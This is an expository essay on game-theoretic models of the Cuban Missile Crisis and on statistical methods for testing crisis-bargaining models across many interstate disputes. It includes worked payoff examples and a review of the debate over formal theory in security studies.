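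In the table, the Soviet Union stays at the compromise, but it would leave if play started from 22 October with the United States moving first. The two calculations differ only in where they start the count, which matters because the theory assumes that play ends after one full circuit.

Some of the moves are also impossible, because nobody can take back an air strike. Brams concedes it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union reinstalling missiles after both a withdrawal and a strike. If we rule out that move, the United States can also reach the compromise by striking first. Brams argues that the Soviet Union moved first because this spared both sides the strike. That is sensible, but it makes the theory compatible with two very different crises.

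### A plain game tree

Brams also built an ordinary game tree in which the compromise is subgame-perfect. We can draw a tree of this kind from his rankings, treating a strike without warning as the "dishonourable" one:

1. The United States strikes at once, which ends the game at 2, 2, or imposes a blockade.
2. The Soviet Union withdraws, which ends the game at 3, 3, or keeps its missiles.
3. The United States strikes, for 4, 1, or merely continues the blockade, for 1, 4.

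At the last decision, the United States strikes, since 4 beats 1. The Soviet Union therefore withdraws, since 3 beats 1, and the United States starts with a blockade, since 3 beats 2. This explanation is simpler than the theory of moves and doesn't require anyone to undo a strike. It also resembles how the advisers worked. Kennedy's special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, recalled that they discussed how the Soviet Union would react to each possible American move, then how the United States would react to that, and so on.

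Whether Kennedy chooses the blockade depends on how he ranked the endings. If he liked a strike best and didn't care whether he gave a warning, an immediate strike would be worth 4 and he would order it. But if he liked the compromise best and a strike second, he would choose the blockade whether or not a warning mattered to him. Several advisers objected to a surprise attack, which suggests that a warning did matter, and Kennedy kept choosing the mildest options, which suggests that he preferred a compromise. So this answer to the second question is fairly robust.

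The ending is less certain, because the Soviet Union withdraws only if it expects a strike. ExComm did plan one for 29 or 30 October, but the recordings show that Kennedy was willing to offer more than he did. If he preferred further concessions to a strike, the Soviet Union would have done better to hold out for them. Khrushchev did hold out once, when he also demanded the removal of US missiles from Turkey, but the tree does not include that move.

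The tree also starts too late to explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. If we add that earlier decision, the Soviet Union foresees the eventual compromise and sends the missiles only if it prefers that outcome to never having sent them. If Soviet leaders regretted the outcome, explaining their decision therefore requires some uncertainty about what the Americans would do.

### What Khrushchev must have believed

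Wagner's 1989 model includes that uncertainty, and he uses it to infer the players' beliefs as well as their preferences from their moves. He thought it extremely unlikely that Khrushchev preferred the final bargain to not sending the missiles. Khrushchev must therefore have thought that Kennedy was unlikely to take military action.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Khrushchev valued keeping the missiles in Cuba at 10, withdrawing them in a bargain at −10, and never sending them at 0. If he thought Kennedy would force a withdrawal with probability s, sending them was worth 10(1 − s) − 10s to him, which is above 0 only if s is below one half. His decision to send them would then show that he thought Kennedy would probably give in. But if the bargain was worth 1 to him, since it protected Cuba from invasion, sending the missiles was worthwhile whatever he believed. Wagner's conclusion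 about Khrushchev's beliefs therefore depends on Wagner's judgement of how much Khrushchev valued the bargain.

In Wagner's account, Khrushchev learned about Kennedy by refusing to stop work on the missile sites and watching what happened. This eventually made a bargain possible, so on this view the crisis was an exercise in gathering information rather than a contest in risk-taking.

### The blockade as a limited response

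Zagare uses the Asymmetric Escalation Game with unknown types, in which a challenger can meet a limited response and then decide whether to escalate. The Soviet Union is the challenger, the missiles are its demand, the blockade is a limited response, and an air strike or invasion would have been an escalation. The game answers the three questions as follows:

- **The missiles.** Khrushchev expected no forceful response, either because Kennedy would be unwilling or because it would be too late by the time the Americans found the missiles.
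- **The blockade.** The Americans were willing to resist but thought that an air strike would carry too great a risk of war.
- **The ending.** The blockade surprised Khrushchev, who concluded that the United States would probably fight at the higher level too. He therefore stopped, and the conflict stayed limited.

There is good evidence for some of these beliefs. On 25 October, Khrushchev told the Presidium that the missiles might have to be removed because "if we fire, they will also fire." He proposed asking for a guarantee that the Americans wouldn't attack Cuba, and the Presidium agreed unanimously. The next day, he received reports that an American attack was imminent and sent Kennedy his offer.

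The timing doesn't fit the game well, though, because the challenger is supposed to learn about the defender from its response, and the Presidium decided to avoid war before Kennedy had announced his. The Soviet leaders may have guessed what was coming, or they may never have been willing to escalate. In the second case, the Soviet Union was a soft challenger, whereas Zagare assumes that it was hard. The payoffs from the earlier table don't show which type it was, because either type could stop after a limited response. A hard challenger stops if it puts the chance of a hard/hard defender above 25%, as in the 1914 example, and a soft one stops if it puts the chance above about 11%.

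The explanation of the blockade also depends on the payoff values. In the earlier table, a limited conflict is worth 60 to the defender. Escalating is worth 90 if the challenger gives way and, for a hard/hard defender, 30 if it doesn't. Such a defender prefers the limited response only if it thinks escalating has a more than one-half chance of leading to war. Zagare takes Kennedy's estimate, between one in three and even, as the risk of war after a strike or invasion, and at those odds this defender would strike. If we raise the value of a limited conflict to 70, which Zagare's assumptions also allow, the threshold falls to one third and Kennedy's choice makes sense.

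The game also does not explain the terms of the bargain. Its tree ends at "limited conflict", before the whole settlement, including the promise not to invade Cuba and the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey. Zagare describes most of the exchanges after 26 October as haggling, which is reasonable if we only want to know why there was no war.

### Can a model built from the facts fail?

The table scores each model on the three questions. "Partly" means the answer needs an extra assumption or fits only some of the facts.

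| Model | Why the missiles? | Why a blockade? | Why a bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | No | Partly | No |
| Dixit and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No |
| Howard | No | Partly | Partly |
| Fraser and Hipel | No | Yes | Partly |
| Brams, theory of moves | No | No | Partly |
| Brams's rankings in a plain tree | No | Yes | Partly |
| Wagner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zagare | Yes | Partly | Partly |

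Wagner has the best score, but Zagare argues that it means little because Wagner inferred the players' preferences and beliefs from their moves, so his model is bound to reproduce those moves. Zagare calls such explanations nearly tautological and adds that Wagner's approach can't rule out other equilibria.

The charge is fair if reproducing the moves is the only test. But Wagner's inferences are also claims about what people thought, and later evidence could contradict them. He published in 1989, before historians could use the Soviet documents. Those documents indicate that Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, which supports Wagner's main inference. Wagner mistakenly thought that the Soviet Union had never put its bombers on alert, and used this as evidence against Schelling. The mistake only slightly weakens his conclusion, because the secrecy of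 the alert also counts against Schelling.

Zagare's defence is that he and Kilgour developed their game for conflicts in general, fixed most of the rankings in advance and applied it to several crises. This gives him less freedom than Wagner had, but he still chose each state's type and beliefs after he knew how the crisis ended, and suitable choices can produce almost any ending. If the challenger is probably hard, and we leave aside the equilibria that Zagare rejects as implausible, the game allows five of its six endings, all except a victory for the defender by escalation. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites and Khrushchev had given way, this would have contradicted the model, unless Zagare had decided that the Americans thought the Soviet Union was probably soft.

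Zagare's explanation therefore escapes the charge only as far as evidence other than the outcome supports the beliefs. That evidence is strong for Khrushchev's original expectation that the Americans would not respond, but weaker for the change of mind that ended the crisis, which Zagare admits historians can't fully explain. The change of mind matters most in his account, because Khrushchev would have escalated, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914, if he had still expected the Americans to back down at the higher level.

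## Testing the models on many disputes

A researcher modelling a single crisis can choose payoffs and beliefs that lead to the ending that occurred. This is much harder with hundreds of disputes, because the same rule has to set the payoffs for all of them. The usual unit is the dyad-year, one pair of states in one year. For each dyad-year, the researcher calculates both states' payoffs from measurable factors such as military strength, solves the tree, and compares the predicted ending with the recorded one.

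A better test than counting correct predictions is whether war is more common where the tree predicts it than where it doesn't. If war broke out in 1% of dyad-years, a rule that always predicted peace would be right 99% of the time while missing every war.

### The International Interaction Game

The best-known attempt of this kind is Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *War and Reason* (1992). In their International Interaction Game, neither state is the challenger from the outset. A chance move decides which state is A, the one that moves first, and which is B. Play then goes as follows:

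1. A makes a demand or stays quiet.
2. If A has made a demand, B gives way or makes a counter-demand. If A has stayed quiet, B leaves the status quo in place or makes a demand of its own, and A then gives way or makes a counter-demand.
3. Once both have made demands, A attacks or holds back.
4. If A attacks, B capitulates or fights. If A holds back, B either negotiates or attacks, and A then capitulates or fights.

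The game has eight endings. Two are the status quo and a negotiation. In the other six, one of the two states gives way to a demand, capitulates to an attack, or starts a war.

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman treat both war and negotiation as gambles over the same two prizes, with the same odds. War has costs that negotiation doesn't, so both states always prefer negotiating to fighting. A state also does worse in a war if the other side attacks first, and worse if it capitulates under attack than if it gives way earlier.

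War can happen even though each state knows the other's payoffs. In an invented example, each state values getting its way at 10 and losing at −10, and A has a 70% chance of winning. Negotiation is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to A and −4 to B.

| Ending | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| B gives way | 10 | −10 |
| A gives way | −10 | 10 |
| Negotiation | 4 | −4 |
| A attacks, B capitulates | 9 | −11 |
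| B attacks, A capitulates | −11 | 9 |
| War started by A | 1 | −8 |
| War started by B | −12 | −7 |

If B attacked, A would capitulate, because −11 beats −12. B would therefore attack if A held back, because 9 beats the −4 from negotiating. A foresees this and attacks first. B then fights back, because −8 beats −11. One step earlier, B answers A's demand with a counter-demand, because −8 beats the −10 from giving way. A makes the demand because it values war at 1 and the status quo at 0. The two states fight although both would rather negotiate.

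More generally, four preferences have to hold for A to start a war. A would capitulate if B attacked, and B would rather force A to capitulate than negotiate. Each side would rather fight a war that A starts than give way to the other's demand. At least one of them must also prefer that war to the status quo, or neither would make a demand. Bueno de Mesquita's *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models* describes this as a commitment problem, because A can't trust B not to attack if A holds back.

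The prediction depends on small differences in the payoffs. If a war started by B were worth −10 to A instead of −12, A would fight back, so B would not attack, and the game would end in negotiation. The prediction also depends on which state the opening chance move selects to go first. With the original payoffs, if B moves first, A gives in to its demand at once, even though A is stronger, because A would capitulate if B attacked. A researcher who does not know which state moved first can't tell which ending the model predicts.

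Michael Gilligan's review of the book questions two of its assumptions. The first is that negotiation and war have the same expected benefits before costs are subtracted. Gilligan thinks a weak state may hope to gain more by fighting, especially if it doubts the stronger state's resolve, and cites the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The second is that the domestic political cost of starting to use force rises with a state's chance of success, so the stronger side faces a higher domestic cost for the same attack.

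### Europe and the rest of the world

To test the game, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman needed numbers for payoffs that nobody can observe. They estimated a state's chance of winning from measures of military, industrial and demographic resources. They estimated what a state stood to gain or lose from the similarity of the two states' alliances, reasoning that states with similar allies have less to disagree about. Alliances are an imperfect guide to how much states disagree. In 1940, for example, the United States had no alliance with Britain but sent it destroyers.

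They compared a version of the theory in which only the international system constrains leaders with one in which domestic politics does too. They found that the second fitted the historical record better, and used it to explain, for instance, why democracies rarely fight each other.

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's sample contained only 707 dyad-years, all from Europe between 1816 and 1970. Bennett and Stam (2000), in *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game*, applied the same methods to the whole international system from 1816 to 1984. Their second article, *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000), concludes that the game "successfully predict[s] behavior". They also released EUGene, software that generates the expected-utility data, so that other researchers could repeat the test.

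Bennett and Stam's later book, *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2003), was less favourable to the game. It compared many theories of conflict on the same data. According to the political scientist Phil Arena, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, other variables did better than those from the game. The game predicted conflict reasonably well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common where the game predicted war than where it didn't.

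Bennett and Stam concluded that the game assumes distinctively Western preferences. Arena replies that we can infer preferences from behaviour in this way only if the leaders were playing this game, which is the point in doubt. He suggests they were playing a different game. The regions have had roughly similar numbers of civil wars since 1816, but the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa have had fewer than half as many interstate wars as Europe. Leaders in those two regions had more to fear from rebels than from neighbours, and the game leaves rebels out.

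Arena's explanation seems more plausible than the cultural one, since most of the Americas is hard to describe as non-Western. But he offers it after seeing where the game failed, so it needs its own test, which is whether a game that includes rebels predicts the conflicts in those two regions better than the original does.

### Why ordinary regressions misread crises

A solved tree predicts one ending with certainty, so a single contrary case refutes the prediction. Researchers therefore usually put that prediction, or the variables behind it, into a statistical model that allows for exceptions. The most common choice is a logit regression, which estimates how the probability of an event such as war changes with each variable. In its usual form, it assumes that this probability always rises or always falls as a variable increases.

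Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, argues that data from states that anticipate each other don't follow this pattern. A defender that becomes more willing to fight is more likely to resist a demand but less likely to receive one, so war may become more or less likely. He used simulated data, where he knew the true relationships, to show that logit can give badly wrong answers. When he reanalysed the International Interaction Game with a method that allows for anticipation, he found "at best modest" support for the game.

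Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, explain the error as omitted-variable bias. The effect of one state's payoffs depends on what the other state will probably do, and the usual regression leaves out the terms for this dependence. Its estimates may show no effect for a variable that has one, or an effect in the wrong direction. Adding more cases doesn't help, because the estimates converge on the wrong values.

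### Solving the tree with errors

Signorino's remedy is to put the uncertainty inside the game. At each decision point, a random shock changes how much the mover values each option. Only the mover sees the shocks, while everyone else knows how large they tend to be. Other players and the researcher can therefore calculate only the probability of each choice. With the most convenient assumption about the shocks, the probability of choosing option x over option y is

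e^(U_x/s) / (e^(U_x/s) + e^(U_y/s)),

where U is the expected payoff without the shock and s measures the size of the shocks. If s is 5, a player chooses an option that is better by 5 about 73% of the time. If s is 1, it does so 99% of the time.

We can apply this to the demand game with the soft challenger, where war is worth −12 to each side, taking s as 5. As in ordinary backward induction, we start at the end:

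1. **The challenger, after resistance.** Attacking is worth −12 and backing down −10, so it attacks with probability 40%.
2. **The defender, after a demand.** Resisting is worth 0.40 × (−12) + 0.60 × 10 = 1.2 and giving way −10, so it resists with probability 90%.
3. **The challenger, at the start.** Resistance leaves it with 0.40 × (−12) + 0.60 × (−10) = −10.8 on average. A demand is therefore worth 0.90 × (−10.8) + 0.10 × 10 = −8.8, compared with 0 for staying quiet, and it makes one with probability 15%.

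Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives an 85% chance of the status quo, 1% that the defender gives way, 8% that the challenger backs down and 5% that war breaks out. Ordinary backward induction predicts the status quo every time. When s is 1, the two methods nearly agree, because the challenger makes a demand only about once in 28,000 opportunities.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium, and researchers used the same idea for the centipede experiments.

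Now suppose we keep the same challenger and vary only how the defender values war:

| War's value to the defender | Challenger makes a demand | Defender resists | War | War, if there is a demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 79% | 17% | 5% | 7% |
| −40 | 48% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| −20 | 19% | 83% | 6% | 33% |
| −12 | 15% | 90% | 5% | 36% |

A defender that dreads war and one that minds it much less face the same 5% risk of war, while one in between faces twice that risk. A logit regression fitted to such cases, with war as the outcome, could easily show no effect of the defender's payoff from war, even though that payoff changes the chance of a demand from 79% to 15%.

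The shocks can represent mistakes by the players, private information about payoffs, or the researcher's inability to measure payoffs that the players know exactly (Signorino 2003). In the third case, the governments may be solving the tree perfectly, and the probabilities describe only the researcher's ignorance. The choice of interpretation matters little in a game with two decisions, but the results for mistakes and for private information differ more as the tree gets more complicated.

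### Estimating the payoffs one decision at a time

So far we have assumed the payoffs. In practice, researchers observe the choices and estimate how variables such as troop strength or trade affect each payoff. The original method estimated all these effects at once and often required custom programming. *Statistical Backwards Induction* (Bas, Signorino and Walker, 2007) replaced it with a series of ordinary logit regressions, starting from the last decision.

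For the demand game, the researcher runs three ordinary regressions, starting with the last move. The first uses only the crises in which the defender resisted, and estimates how the challenger's choice between attacking and backing down depends on the chosen variables. This gives a predicted probability of attack for every case. The second regression explains whether the defender resists. To account for what the defender expects to happen next, the researcher multiplies the variables that affect its payoff from war by the probability of attack, and those that affect its payoff from a retreat by the probability of a retreat. The third regression explains the original demand in the same way, using what the challenger expects.

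The later regressions treat the predicted probabilities as if they were known exactly, which makes their results look more precise than they are. To correct this, Bas and colleagues draw many random samples with replacement from the original data, repeat all the steps on each sample, and see how much the estimates vary.

In simulations with 500 cases and a true effect of 1, the stepwise method's estimates averaged 1.05 and the original method's 1.10, with almost the same spread. Both averages were closer to 1 with 5,000 cases. Bas and colleagues also repeated David Leblang's 2003 study of speculative attacks on currencies, in which markets decide whether to attack a fixed exchange rate and governments decide whether to defend it. The two methods led to the same conclusions about which variables mattered, although some estimates differed noticeably. For example, the estimated effect of interest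 rates on the government's choice was 1.93 with one method and 1.33 with the other.

That study had 7,240 monthly observations but only 88 attacks, so the estimates for governments rested on 88 decisions. Crisis data have the same problem. Given the probabilities we calculated above, 1,000 opportunities for a demand would produce about 133 cases of resistance, and these would be the only evidence about whether the challenger prefers war to backing down.

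The stepwise method works only if the tree can be solved backward. It can't handle simultaneous moves, or games in which the defender learns about the challenger from its demand. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) offers a different estimator for the second case, one that accounts for private information and learning.

Most applications have used games with a few decisions. Signorino and Tarar (2006) studied crises in which a state threatens another state's ally, because they considered earlier statistical tests of deterrence highly problematic for the reasons above. Others have used such models to study congressional elections, presidential vetoes and the list of countries that the United States accuses of protecting intellectual property poorly. Rosa and Benati, and separately Corneo, recently went back to modelling a particular case, the war in Ukraine, with payoffs chosen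 by judgement.

### Crises that never happened

Many data sets contain only crises, since nobody records the demands that a government considered and dropped. In the last column of the table, which covers only cases where the challenger made a demand, war follows 7% of the time when the defender dreads it and 36% of the time when the defender minds it much less. Someone with only this evidence might advise the defender to weaken its army. But the better-prepared defender receives far fewer demands, and its risk of war across all opportunities to make a demand is no higher.

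Including every pair of states in every year solves that problem but makes it harder to identify why a pair stayed at peace. Bolivia and Thailand have never fought, but it would be absurd to credit deterrence. A year of peace between two states may mean that a threat worked, that a potential challenger would have backed down anyway, or that the two had nothing to dispute. These cases differ in the game tree only in their payoffs, so errors in measuring the value of the status quo lead directly to errors about deterrence. Limiting the sample to neighbours and great powers helps, but it requires deciding in advance which states might have fought.

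Statisticians use selection models for samples that an earlier process has filtered. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) examines how these relate to strategic models, which also explain how cases enter the sample. In a strategic model, a challenger makes its demand partly because of what it expects the defender to do, whereas a standard selection model links the two sides' decisions only statistically.

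### Different models with the same predictions

A model can fit the data well and still be wrong about why states fight. For example, when 20% of challengers were hard, the demand game with private information ended in the status quo 75% of the time, in a concession 12.5%, in a retreat 2.5% and in war 10%.

The model with errors can produce exactly the same figures without bluffing or private types. Suppose war is worth −3.1 to the challenger and −15 to the defender, the status quo is worth 8.3 to the challenger, and the other payoffs and s are unchanged. The challenger then makes a demand 25% of the time, the defender resists half of these demands, and the challenger attacks after 80% of the refusals. No amount of data on the four endings alone could distinguish the two models.

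The two models differ, however, in what happens when the defender's army improves and war becomes less bad for it. In the model with errors, the defender resists more often. In the bluffing model, it still resists half the time, but the challenger bluffs less often. A researcher with good data on many defenders of different strength could therefore tell which model is closer to the truth.

That requires measuring the defender's payoff from war, which again means relying on proxies. If troop numbers are a poor guide to how a government feels about war, resistance may seem unrelated to strength even if the model with errors is correct, and the researcher would wrongly favour the bluffing explanation. Researchers can also estimate only how large the payoffs are relative to the errors, because doubling all the payoffs and s leaves every probability unchanged.

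Games with several equilibria are even harder to test. Zagare and Slantchev acknowledge that theory gives little guidance when a model has several solutions for the same payoffs, and that this may seriously hinder testing. If one equilibrium ends in a concession and another in war, the researcher needs a rule to predict which one governments will play, and a failed prediction may be due to that rule rather than the model.

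### The dispute over formal theory

In 1999, the same year as Signorino's article, Stephen Walt questioned the value of formal models in security studies in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis*. He noted that leading departments by then expected to employ game theorists. He said that theories should be "precise, logically consistent, original, and empirically valid", and concluded from several prominent works that formal models offered few new insights about security. According to the summary of the exchange in *Rational Choice and Security Studies* (Brown, Coté and colleagues, 2000), he also argued that the models lacked empirical support and had contributed little to the study of current security problems.

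Several modellers replied in the same journal. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow argued that logical consistency is a theory's first test, because an inconsistent theory can't help anyone understand international politics. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, accused Walt of tolerating inconsistency and defended formal models as protection against bad arguments. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, described herself as a consumer rather than a producer of such work. She counted the methods used in six leading journals between 1994 and 1998 and found no sign that formal theory was about to take over the field.

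Consistency is a good reason to write down a tree, but it doesn't answer Walt's complaint about evidence, which was a strong one. The International Interaction Game was the most ambitious attempt to test a crisis model on many disputes, and both Signorino's reanalysis and Bennett and Stam's later comparison gave unfavourable results.

Walt's charge that formal work produces nothing original is weaker. For decades, scholars disagreed about whether an even balance of power prevents war or causes it. If Powell's 1996 model is right, the balance matters only in relation to what each state already has. Suppose a state's losses from war would be worth a tenth of the disputed territory. With an even chance of winning, it expects to gain 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the territory's value by fighting, so it has reason to threaten war if it holds a tenth of the territory but not if it holds half. With a 90%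 chance, it expects 0.8, and has no reason to fight if it already holds 85%. So studies that relate war only to the balance of power could easily find no consistent pattern, and Zagare and Slantchev say that such studies have found none.

Formal work can also produce claims clear enough to be shown wrong. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and a co-author put the theory that states balance against each other into mathematical form. Their version implied that states able to turn a losing coalition into a winning one never disappear. Bueno de Mesquita points out that Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union were such states and did disappear. This counts against the theory of balancing, and it would have been harder to show when the theory was only a verbal argument.

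Powell's result has been tested less. Testing it requires measuring how far the distribution of benefits between two states departs from their relative power, and benefits such as influence over a neighbour are harder to count than soldiers. About ten years after Walt's article, Zagare and Slantchev still described Powell's hypotheses as not fully tested.
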